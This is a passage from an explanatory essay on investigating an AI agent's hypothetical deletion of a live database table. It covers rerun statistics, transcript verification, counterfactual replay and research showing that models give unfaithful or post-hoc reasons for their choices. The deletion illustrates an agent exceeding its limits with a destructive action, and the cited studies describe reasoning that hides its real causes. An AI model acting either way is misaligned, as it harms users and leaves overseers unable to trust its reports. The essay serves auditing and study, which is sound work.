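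The engineer must also restore everything the model read or used, and some of it may no longer exist. If the provider has retired the model, the retailer can't rerun it. If somebody has since added "confirm every deletion" to the system prompt, a rerun tests the corrected prompt rather than the one in use during the accident. Many agents also search company documents through an index. If the company has rebuilt the index, the same search may return different passages, and an old migration note that misled the agent might not appear. The output of a live tool may change too. By the next week, customers_v2 may no longer be the largest table in the list. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, calls rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later "a new experiment".

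Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the investigator freezes the tools' responses or their environment. If the agent behaves differently in a live rerun, new data may be the cause. A controlled replay removes that explanation, but saved responses cover only the queries the agent made the first time. If the retailer's agent asked for table sizes on the night and asks for dates of last change in the replay, the log will not contain those dates, but a restored copy of the whole database would provide them.

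Some systems save the model's responses as well as the tools'. The software in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each response under a hash of the full request and returns it whenever the same request is made again. *NovaFabric* includes a similar mode. The retailer's engineer could use such a replay to check whether the scaffolding had passed on the deletion command correctly. The replay would delete customers_v2 every time because it repeats the recorded command without running the model, so it can't show how likely the model was to issue that command.

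*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a result can be traced without rerunning the model if the records link the input, tool calls, checks and outcome. Such records are enough to establish what happened, but the retailer still has to run the model to estimate whether the agent would do the same again.

The investigator must also decide what counts as the same behaviour. Khatchadourian gave agents 50 invented problems with financial data. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three trials on 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, the agent quarantined a record with a negative trade price all three times, but called the tool for alerting a human only in the first trial. An investigator who compared only the final decisions would report a successful reproduction and not notice that the alert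 was missing from two of the trials.

### Checking a transcript without repeating it

Sometimes an investigator only needs to know whether the logged text came from the claimed model with the claimed settings. A provider may have used a cheaper version of the model, or its server may have had a bug. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. The bug stopped the software from picking the most likely tokens, and users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. If the retailer's agent had run on a server with such a bug, rewriting its prompt would not have addressed the cause.

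Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, tests for such problems and tolerates rounding differences. The verifier needs a trusted copy of the model, the prompt, the logged output and the seed, and proceeds as follows:

1. The verifier feeds the prompt and the logged output through the model as a single text. The model therefore scores each token after the words that actually came before it, and one mismatch can't derail everything that follows.
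2. At each position, the verifier adds the random numbers from the seed to the model's scores and finds the token with the highest total.
3. If the logged token is the same, the gap is zero. If not, the gap is the difference between the two totals.
4. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with those from runs known to be honest.

In symbols, let v be the verifier's token, l the logged one, z a token's score, g its random number and T the temperature. The gap is:

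gap = (z_v + T × g_v) − (z_l + T × g_l)

Suppose the log contains "customers", but the verifier computes a total of 2.31 for customers_v2 and 2.30 for customers. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01. If the totals were 3.1 and 0.4, the gap of 2.7 would suggest a different model, seed or setting, or an altered log.

In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The researchers then tested whether the method could detect runs with a deliberate fault, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of faulty from honest runs. The method detected 4-bit quantization, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its parameters less precisely, with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It generally detected a wrong seed within 100–500 tokens and milder compression of the model's working memory within about 1,000–5,000.

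A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and detected 4-bit quantization from only two tokens. But the provider has to save the fingerprints while the model runs, and they do not show whether the software sampled the tokens correctly.

Token-DiFR is better at finding a persistent fault in a service than at authenticating one short transcript. Karvonen and colleagues write that single tokens usually carry too little information for a reliable verdict, so a single altered table name might go undetected. The method also works less well when the verifier's hardware differs from the provider's. When the honest runs came from several types of GPU setup, the standard score for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the claimed 1.0.

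A verifier with identical hardware and software can also regenerate just part of the text. In *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) took 32.13 seconds to generate a 792-token answer and 2.59 seconds to check its last 50 tokens. Such a spot check can miss changes elsewhere, so they propose that several verifiers check different segments at random.

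All these checks require a copy of the model, which providers of closed models don't share. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit a model without one. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the model without revealing it, and records the scores as the model runs. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and later asks the provider to prove that the scores were close to those of the committed model. The scheme slows the service by about 1%, but it needs the provider's cooperation. It is also designed to catch a provider that cheats on at least a tenth of its requests, so it would be little help in investigating one night's deletion.

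A provider could in principle prove a particular run after an accident, but this is still slow. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a single run of the model Llama-2-70B took about 13.9 hours to carry out and prove, not counting the initial setup.

### Whether exact reproduction is possible

A language model's execution can sometimes be reproduced exactly, so Guo and colleagues go too far in calling this "infeasible" in general on the grounds that numerical nondeterminism is unavoidable. Thinking Machines obtained 1,000 identical texts from a large model by changing its kernels, and Vosti passed every comparison its developers made. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem", not a fundamental limit. A company can save the seed, fix the order of additions, and preserve the model, its tools and its documents. Each of these measures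 costs money or slows the system, so a provider that leaves them out has made a commercial choice.

The evidence comes mostly from open-weight text models. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found that image generators also give different results at different batch sizes, even with a fixed seed. Its authors knew of no tested remedy for this problem in image generators.

Guo and colleagues' claim is much closer to the truth for an outside auditor. The retailer rents its agent, so it can't choose the kernels or GPUs, might not be able to control the temperature, and can't keep a retired model running. Its next contract could require a deterministic mode and guarantee access to each model version for a set period, but that would not help with a deletion that has already happened.

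If the provider had taken all these measures and the engineer could reproduce that night's run exactly, the agent would write the same chain of thought and delete customers_v2 again. The engineer would then know that this model, with this input and this seed, produces that command, and could rule out a falsified log. The engineer still wouldn't know whether the agent picked the table because its columns matched those of the old one or because it was the largest, since both facts were in the input each time. To find out, the engineer would have to change one of them, such as the table's size, and run the agent again.

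## What repeated runs can show about a single decision

Suppose the engineer makes customers_v2 smaller in a restored copy of the database and reruns the agent with fresh random draws, and this time the agent leaves the table alone. The smaller size may be the reason, or the agent may have drawn different tokens that would have led it to leave the larger table alone too. Because of this ambiguity, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, study how changing the prompt alters the probability of a behaviour.

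In one example, the early language model GPT-2 responded 100 times to the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". A program that rates the sentiment of text scored most stories as negative, but some as positive. Without the word "horrible", the average score rose above zero, though GPT-2 still wrote a good number of negative stories. The word made a negative story more likely but didn't determine the tone of each one.

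The retailer likewise has to ask how often the agent deletes customers_v2 in these circumstances, and the answer depends on where the reruns start. If they start from the prompt, the agent might delete the table in 2% of runs. If they start just before the command, with that night's chain of thought already in place, the figure might be 90%, because that text ends with the remark that deleting customers_v2 would free the most space. The engineer also has to decide what counts as a repeat, since deleting another live table could do as much harm but wouldn't be included in a count of customers_v2 deletions. The calculations below count customers_v2 deletions in runs that start from the prompt.

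### The chance of seeing a repeat

Let p be the probability that a single rerun deletes the table. The rerun leaves the table alone with probability 1 − p, so n independent reruns all leave it alone with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one deletion is therefore:

P(at least one repeat) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2%, the results are:

| Reruns | Chance of no deletion | Chance of at least one |
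|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 20 | 67% | 33% |
| 100 | 13% | 87% |
| 149 | 5% | 95% |

The last row comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98, or 148.3.

An engineer who stops after 20 reruns would miss this fault two times out of three. The fault would still matter to the retailer, because an agent that does this job every night would delete the table about seven times a year.

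### What a clean set of reruns rules out

In a real investigation nobody knows p, so the engineer has to reason backwards from the result. Suppose 100 reruns produce no deletions. The engineer looks for the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

At any higher rate, a clean result would be even less likely. The engineer can therefore report, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no more than about 3%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. With more than about 30 runs, the upper limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the exact formula, the limit is about 14% after 20 clean reruns, about 1% after 300, and 0.1% after about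 3,000.

Failing to reproduce the deletion is therefore only weak evidence in the agent's favour. An agent that deletes the table in 2% of runs will complete 100 runs without deleting it about one time in eight. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly warns that zero recorded events in a drug trial do not prove the drug harmless, and that a reviewer should ask how thoroughly the trial looked for them. If the retailer's test software records only database errors, for example, it won't detect a deletion that succeeds.

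The engineer can't add the original run to the count and report a deletion rate of 1 in 101. The company is investigating that run because it deleted the table, so including it would bias the estimate upwards. Logs from all the agent's earlier clean-up jobs would be a fairer addition, if the jobs were similar.

### Conditions for counting reruns

The formulas assume that every rerun has the same chance of a deletion and that no rerun affects another. The reruns have to use the same model that ran on the night. If the provider updates it after the sixtieth rerun, the total mixes two rates, and the retailer may not be able to tell which deletions came from which version. The context and settings have to match too, including the system prompt, the list of tables and the temperature.

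Independence is easy to lose by accident. If the engineer uses a deterministic mode with the same seed each time, 100 reruns are one run copied 100 times. Ten seeds used ten times each give only ten independent runs, and a clean result is then still consistent with a rate of up to 26%. Reruns can also lose independence if the agent saves notes for later sessions, because a note from one rerun ("do not touch customers_v2") may change the next.

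Finally, the reruns must have no live side effects, because a rerun with access to the live database could repeat the accident. Each rerun also needs its own copy of the database. If the twelfth rerun deletes customers_v2 from a shared copy, none of the later ones can delete it, and the count will never go above one.

### Comparing suspected causes

The prompt told the agent to remove "tables that nobody needs", and the engineer suspects this wording because the agent had to guess which tables the phrase covered. The engineer runs the agent 300 times with the original prompt and 300 times without the phrase. The agent deletes customers_v2 six times with the phrase and twice without it.

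The rate has fallen by two-thirds, but the evidence that the phrase made a difference is weak. If it made none, each of the eight deletions would be about equally likely to fall in either batch, like a coin toss. Eight tosses have 256 possible outcomes. Of these, 37 have at least six heads (28 have six, 8 have seven and 1 has eight), and another 37 have at least six tails. The chance of a split at least as uneven as six to two is therefore 74/256, or about 0.29. This is the two-sided p-value, which counts both directions because removing the phrase could also have made deletions more common.

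With 3,000 runs of each prompt and the same rates, the counts would be 60 and 20. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times, so the engineer would have strong evidence that the phrase matters. If the true rates are 2% and 0.67%, the engineer needs about 1,200 runs of each prompt for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. If a smaller test finds no clear difference, the phrase may still matter.

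Testing many phrases creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If the engineer tests 20 harmless phrases and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A phrase that appears to have affected the decision in the first round needs a second test with new runs.

Goethals and colleagues used only ten runs per prompt in most of their experiments. In one, they gave a model news headlines and used another program to classify the political slant of the articles the model wrote. For a headline that produced right-leaning articles in eight runs out of ten, they counted a word as an explanation if masking it brought that number below five. A fall from eight to four would meet that test, but its p-value is about 0.17. They present the method as a proof of concept and let the user choose the number of runs. For a rare event like the deletion, the user would need many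 more than ten.

The researchers masked words with underscores so the model could still tell that something was there, and they note that an investigator could delete or paraphrase the words instead. The choice affects what the comparison tests. If the engineer only deletes the phrase "tables that nobody needs", the agent may look for something other than tables to remove. If the engineer replaces the phrase with a list of named tables, the agent no longer has to choose which ones to remove. The agent may delete tables less often in both cases, but for different reasons.

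Using the same random draws for both batches might reduce the number of runs needed to compare two prompts for one model. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that this kind of pairing can reduce the number of samples needed to compare different models reliably.

### From the rate to one night's deletion

Suppose the large test confirms that the agent deletes the table in 2% of runs with the phrase and 0.67% without it. The phrase triples the risk, but it may still not have caused the deletion on the night in question. Oberst and Sontag (2019) note in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that a finding of fault in medical malpractice requires proof that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the substandard care. The probability of necessity is the chance that a harm that occurred would not have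 occurred without the suspected cause.

Suppose the engineer could run the agent twice on each of 3,000 sets of random draws, once with the phrase and once without, and the agent deleted the table in 60 runs with the phrase and 20 without. If all 20 sets that led to deletion without the phrase also led to deletion with it, the other 40 of the 60 deletions depended on the phrase, and the probability of necessity is 67%. If none of those 20 sets led to deletion with the phrase, all 60 deletions depended on it, and the probability is 100%. In both cases, ordinary reruns would show deletion rates of 2% with the phrase and 0.67% without it.

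Equal rates also don't show whether a particular deletion depended on the phrase. If the agent deletes the table 60 times with each prompt, the same 60 sets of draws may lead to deletion under both prompts, in which case the phrase never mattered. Or the two prompts may lead to deletion on entirely different sets, in which case every deletion with the phrase depended on it.

Doctors face this problem whenever a patient dies after treatment. They can assume that the treatment never saves a patient who would have died without it, and for a yes-or-no outcome this kind of assumption is enough to determine the probability of necessity. Oberst and Sontag call such assumptions plausible but untestable. An engineer studying a language model may not need one, because they can rerun the model with the same random draws and a different prompt.

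### Replaying the same draws

The usual sampling method, which adds a random number to each token's score, can be written in terms of probabilities:

token = argmax (log p_i + g_i)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, g_i is its random number, and argmax means "take the token with the highest total". To draw each g_i from what is called the Gumbel distribution, a program takes a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(−ln u). The probability of choosing token i is then exactly p_i.

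The formula separates the model's contribution to the choice, log p_i, from chance, g_i. Once the values of g_i are fixed, nothing random is left. The engineer can remove the phrase, have the model compute new probabilities, and add the old random numbers to their logarithms.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this by saving the state of the random number generator at every token. The initial seed isn't enough when an investigator edits a text partway through, because the program would restart the sequence of random numbers and match them to the wrong positions. In one test, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again using the saved random numbers. The next sentence came out the same, but the ending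 changed from regret to a reunion with a lost love. When they instead removed the word "trusty" from the description of her ship, only the last few words changed.

If nobody saved the draws, an investigator can infer some that would have produced the logged text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use the following procedure:

1. At each position in the logged text, compute log p_i for every possible token.
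2. Draw a winning total for the token that appears in the log. The highest total has a known distribution, so this takes one random draw.
3. Draw a total for every other token from that token's own distribution, restricted to values below the winning total.
4. Subtract log p_i from each total to get g_i.
5. Run the changed model with these values of g_i. If the new text is longer than the old one, use fresh draws for the rest.

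Many sets of random draws could have produced the same text, so the engineer has to repeat the procedure. If the table survives in 70% of the replays without the phrase, the estimated probability of necessity is 70%.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method by editing GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then replaying 75 texts in which the original model had placed it in Paris. The museum was in Rome in 54.6% of the replays and in Paris in the rest. Other details also changed. In one text, the Louvre's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. In a replay of the deletion, one different word early in the chain of thought could likewise lead to a different command. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the method to student writing and changes the model's input instead of the model. The retailer would need to do the same to test the phrase.

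### Why the sampler matters

Other samplers can produce tokens with the same probabilities as the Gumbel method. One divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as one token's probability, then draws a random point and takes the token whose segment contains it. An auditor can't use ordinary reruns to tell this sampler from the Gumbel method, but the two can give different answers about what would have happened on a particular night.

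Oberst and Sontag illustrate this with four outcomes. Their numbers could describe the agent's next step, if deletions were much more common than in the earlier examples:

| Next step | Original prompt | Without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old_orders | 25% | 0% |
| Delete customers_v2 | 25% | 25% |
| Delete customers | 30% | 25% |
| Ask an engineer | 20% | 50% |

The agent deleted customers_v2. If the sampler arranges its segments in the table's order, the random point must have been between 0.25 and 0.50. Without the phrase, that range corresponds to "delete customers", so the agent would have deleted the old table instead. If the sampler puts "ask an engineer" before "delete customers", the same range corresponds to asking, and the agent would have deleted nothing. The Gumbel method gives a 77% chance that the agent would have deleted customers_v2 anyway and a 23% chance that it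 would have asked. All three samplers match the percentages in the table, but depending on which one the server used, an investigator could conclude that the phrase caused the agent to delete customers_v2 or that it probably made no difference.

The switch to "delete customers" is odd, because removing the phrase made that deletion less likely and left the probability of deleting customers_v2 unchanged. The Gumbel method rules out such switches because it changes a token only if the new token's probability has risen relative to the original token's. This property is called counterfactual stability. In a comparison by Chatzi and colleagues, replays with the segment method differed more from the original texts than replays with the Gumbel method did.

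Stability does not make the Gumbel method correct in every case. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal's objection that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application. Other samplers are also stable. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the Gumbel distribution is the only one that works if a sampler adds independent random numbers from a single distribution to the scores of three or more tokens, but they accept that samplers can be built differently. They defend their choice partly by its long use in research on how people make decisions.

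An accident investigator has a more practical way to decide, because the server ran a particular program that night. The retailer should ask the provider for the sampling code, including any step that discards unlikely tokens, and for the seed or the saved generator states. If the provider has these and the server was running in a deterministic mode during the accident, a single replay without the phrase could show whether the agent would still have deleted the table. Without the seed or saved states, the engineer can only estimate a probability, and that estimate depends on a guess about the sampler if the code is missing. The retailer would still know from the 6,000 ordinary runs that the phrase tripled the rate of deletions, which is reason enough to rewrite the prompt.

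## How reasons are produced after a decision

The retailer's engineer needs thousands of runs to measure how one phrase in the prompt affects deletions. Asking the agent for its reason took one question, and it replied that it had thought customers_v2 was a duplicate. The value of that reply depends on how the agent produced it. People, explanation software and language models can all come up with a plausible reason through a process that has little to do with the original decision.

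### People

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. They laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row, asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and then asked why. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

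In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words. They expected the pair "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Eight pairs of this kind doubled the share of expected answers, on average, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but hardly any gave a pair as the reason for an answer. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

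Those reasons may well have been true, and some students may have given the expected word because of them. Since 10% gave the word without memorising the pair, perhaps half of those who gave it after memorising the pair would have done so anyway. The experiment shows that many students' reasons left out an important cause, but it doesn't show which students' reasons did. The retailer has the same difficulty in telling whether the phrase in its prompt caused one particular night's deletion.

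When asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them, but these reports were still unreliable. For some words, nobody reported an influence. For others, the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had probably affected.

Nisbett and Wilson also recount a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. The experimenter, Maier, casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, people thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. When pressed, slightly less than a third said that the hint had helped. Maier first showed some participants a different hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had established was useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played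 any part. A witness may likewise agree with a cause that an investigator suggests, whether or not it played any part.

These experiments don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, but they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. The philosophy article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to detect.

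Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted every later sign of detection. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

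Some explanations fitted only the swapped-in face. For example, participants cited dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. Other explanations fitted only the original choice. Independent raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those given for swapped photographs and those given for real choices. An interviewer therefore could not have identified the false reasons by how confident or specific they sounded.

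Detection rates vary a good deal between experiments. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34.4% of swaps between neutral faces and 17.8% of swaps between sad ones. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, 119 participants detected 18.9% of swaps immediately and 60.9% at some point.

The late detections raise the possibility that people notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this with 64 people in two computer experiments (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 2025). In the experiment with colour photographs, participants pointed out 56% of the swaps as they happened. When they saw all the pairs again afterwards, they identified 84% of the swapped ones. Their pupils had also widened during swaps they didn't mention. Across both experiments, the researchers estimate that participants had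 noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report.

Ten participants in the photograph experiment reported no swaps while it was running. Nine later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture they were shown. The evidence is weaker for faces. Participants later identified only 29% of the face swaps they hadn't reported, and also picked out some pairs that nobody had swapped. Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not fully apply to card tricks performed in person.

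If they are right, many "choice-blind" people knew their own choices better than their explanations suggested. The explanations were still false, and a transcript of them would mislead an auditor whether or not the person had noticed the swap. Noticing matters for the next step of an investigation, because only people who noticed the swap can correct their account in a well-designed follow-up interview, as many of Grassi and colleagues' participants did.

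### Explanation tools

Many systems that make decisions about people, such as credit-scoring models, produce only a number. Companies that want a reason for the number often use a surrogate explanation, which is a simple model fitted to the complex model's outputs. One widely used tool is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain why a lender's model refused an applicant, LIME works as follows:

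1. It creates many variations of the application, for example with a higher income or a different postcode.
2. It runs the lender's model on each variation and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to variations that closely resemble the real application.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the scores, and presents the features with the largest weights as the reasons.

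In symbols, let f be the lender's model, g a candidate simple model, x the real application and π_x(z) the weight of variation z. LIME looks for the g that minimises:

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The term L measures how badly g fits the scores near x, commonly as the sum of π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the variations. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, such as the number of features g uses. The best surrogate is therefore accurate near x and short enough for a person to read.

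Neither term requires the surrogate to use the same features as the lender's model. Suppose every applicant from the north of a city has a low income and every applicant from the south has a high one. The model gives northern applicants 30 points and southern applicants 80, and the lender approves anyone with at least 50. Two surrogates are available:

| Applicant | Lender's model | 30 points, plus 50 for high income | 30 points, plus 50 for a southern postcode |
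|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, north | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| High income, south | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Both surrogates have zero error on these applicants and use one feature each, so they score equally on the objective. But a refused applicant would get income as the reason from one and postcode from the other. Income is a common ground for refusing a loan, but refusing one because of postcode could amount to illegal discrimination if the city's districts are divided by ethnicity.

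LIME usually changes features separately, which may show whether the lender's model relied on income or postcode. It creates artificial applicants with a low income and a southern postcode and checks how the model scores them. However, no such applicant appeared in the data, so the model may never have learned how to score one, and the score it gives may be an accident of its training. An auditor who has only the records of past decisions, perhaps because the lender has replaced the model, can't tell which feature the model relied on.

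Another family of tools uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. His method adds the members one at a time, notes how much each one's arrival raises the winnings, and averages the result over every possible order of arrival. Explanation tools treat the features as the members and the model's score as the winnings. With two features, the share of income is:

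φ(income) = ½ [v(income) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(both) − v(postcode)]

Here v is the average score when the tool is given only the features in brackets. There is more than one reasonable way for the tool to fill in the missing features.

Suppose the lender's model uses only income, and half of the applicants come from each side of the city. The average score is 55, so the refused applicant's score of 30 is 25 points below average, and the tool must divide those 25 points between income and postcode. When income is missing, the tool might fill it in from applicants with the same postcode. A northern postcode then implies a low income, so v(postcode) is 30, as are v(income) and v(both). Income's share is ½ (30 − 55) + ½ (30 − 30) = −12.5, and postcode gets the other −12.5.

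Alternatively, the tool might fill in a missing income using the incomes of all applicants, whatever their postcode. Then v(postcode) is 55, because the postcode alone doesn't change the model's score. Income's share becomes ½ (30 − 55) + ½ (30 − 55), or −25, and the postcode's share is 0.

One surrogate attributes all 25 points to the postcode, one version of the Shapley calculation attributes half, and the other version attributes none. The last result describes how this model works, while the even split reflects what a postcode reveals about an applicant. Each calculation correctly follows its own method, so checking the arithmetic would not settle which account to believe. A lender with an interest in the outcome could choose the account that makes it look best.

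### Models asked to explain themselves

When the retailer's engineer asks, "Why did you delete customers_v2?", the scaffolding adds the question to the transcript and feeds the whole text to the model. The model then generates a new reply from that text, one token at a time, as it would any other reply. No step in this process retrieves the calculations that led to the deletion. If the engineer gave the same transcript to a different model, that model would probably write an equally fluent first-person explanation, even though it had never touched the database.

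If the same model reads the same transcript, it repeats many of its original calculations, and these can affect what it writes. But it has learned to write likely or well-rated text, which doesn't guarantee that it will report those calculations correctly. The wording of the question also affects the reply. If the engineer asks why the agent thought the table was a duplicate, the text that the model has to continue already contains the word "duplicate".

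A model's explanation of a calculation can differ from how it did the calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues traced what happened inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the model used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while other parts did further addition. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The answer was correct and the school method does work, but the description left out the lookup table. The model had presumably seen the school method in many texts, and few texts could have taught it to describe its own internal workings.

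A model that explains a past decision also knows the outcome, and this influences what it writes. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, study models that receive a question with its answer and write the reasoning that connects them. Developers use such texts to train other models. Peng and colleagues measure the influence of the answer with entropy, H, which is zero when the next token is certain and grows as more tokens become likely. Their "trajectory anchoring" is the average, over all tokens in the reasoning, of:

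H(next token, given the question and the text so far) − H(next token, given the question, the answer and the text so far)

If two words are equally likely when the model can't see the answer, the entropy is 1 bit. If seeing the answer makes one of them certain, the entropy falls to zero, and that token adds 1 bit to the total. A high average means the answer shaped the reasoning throughout.

Peng and colleagues told the model not to reveal the answer until the end. The reasoning then contained fewer words from the answer, but trajectory anchoring rose. They compare this to people who try not to think of something and have to keep it in mind to avoid it. Their experiments used Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small open-weight model, and did not involve agents explaining their own actions. Still, the results give the retailer's engineer some reason to doubt that an instruction such as "explain your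 decision without using hindsight" would work.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) describes a multi-agent experiment in which many reasons were certainly written after the decision. Language-model agents decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts and gave a short reason each time. The software estimated the probability of each action from the model's token scores and drew the action separately from the text, so an agent could argue for dismissal when the drawn action was escalation. According to the paper's appendix, the reason contradicted the drawn action in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions in which other agents could see the reasons. The software discarded these reasons. It had the model write a new reason to fit the action in 11.0% of the decisions and left the reason empty in the remaining 16.2%.

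Magistrali and Shani describe the replacements as post hoc justifications. The contradiction rate comes from their method of drawing actions, especially when the two actions were about equally likely, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary agents contradict themselves. The replacements matter more for audits, because each was written to support an action that a random draw had already fixed, and it would look just like an original reason in a log that kept only the final text. To tell them apart, an investigator would need a record of the discarded text, or at least a mark against each regenerated reason.

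### Reasons written before the answer

A chain of thought seems better evidence than a later explanation because the model writes it before it acts. The retailer's agent noted that deleting customers_v2 would free the most space before it issued the command, so the note can't be a response to the engineer's question. But a model can settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, or use a fact that it leaves out of the reasoning.

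Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B for a new question even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. As in the stockings experiment, position was a hidden cause of the choice, and the stated reasons referred only to the choice's merits.

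Both models are long out of date, and neither was trained to work through problems at length, as newer "reasoning models" are. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They inserted hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that the answer is C, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Chains of thought that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did, so an auditor shouldn't treat length as evidence that the stated reasoning is faithful.

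A model's reasoning can look like an honest derivation even when the model worked backwards from a hint. Barez and colleagues describe how Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote several steps that ended in 4, including an intermediate value of 0.8. When the researchers analysed its internal workings, they found that it had worked backwards from 4 to get an intermediate value that would lead there.

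Hints are an artificial way to influence a model, and Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. One of their tests, as summarised in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), used pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Some models systematically favoured either yes or no and wrote reasoning to support each answer. If a model answers yes to both questions, at least one of its arguments must be wrong, even if each looks sensible alone.

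Arcuschin and colleagues also found models that made a mistake in one step and used the correct value later without mentioning the correction. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 cm when it should be 13 cm, then adds 13 to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have obtained the 13 in some way it didn't write down. This kind of unfaithfulness is fairly easy to spot because the text contradicts itself. On hard competition problems, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models sometimes made an illogical leap and still reached the correct solution.

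### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues looked inside models for an answer that was already present before the chain of thought began. They used five small open-weight models, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, and four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to decide whether a statement contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed logically, whether a social interaction was acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The procedure was:

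1. Give the model a question, followed by "Let's think step by step:", and record its internal activations at the colon. Activations are the numbers that the model computes while it processes a text.
2. Let the model write its reasoning and answer.
3. Repeat this for 500 questions. Average the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that points from "no" towards "yes".
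4. For 500 new questions, measure how closely the activations at the colon match that direction, and use this to predict the answer before the model has written any reasoning.

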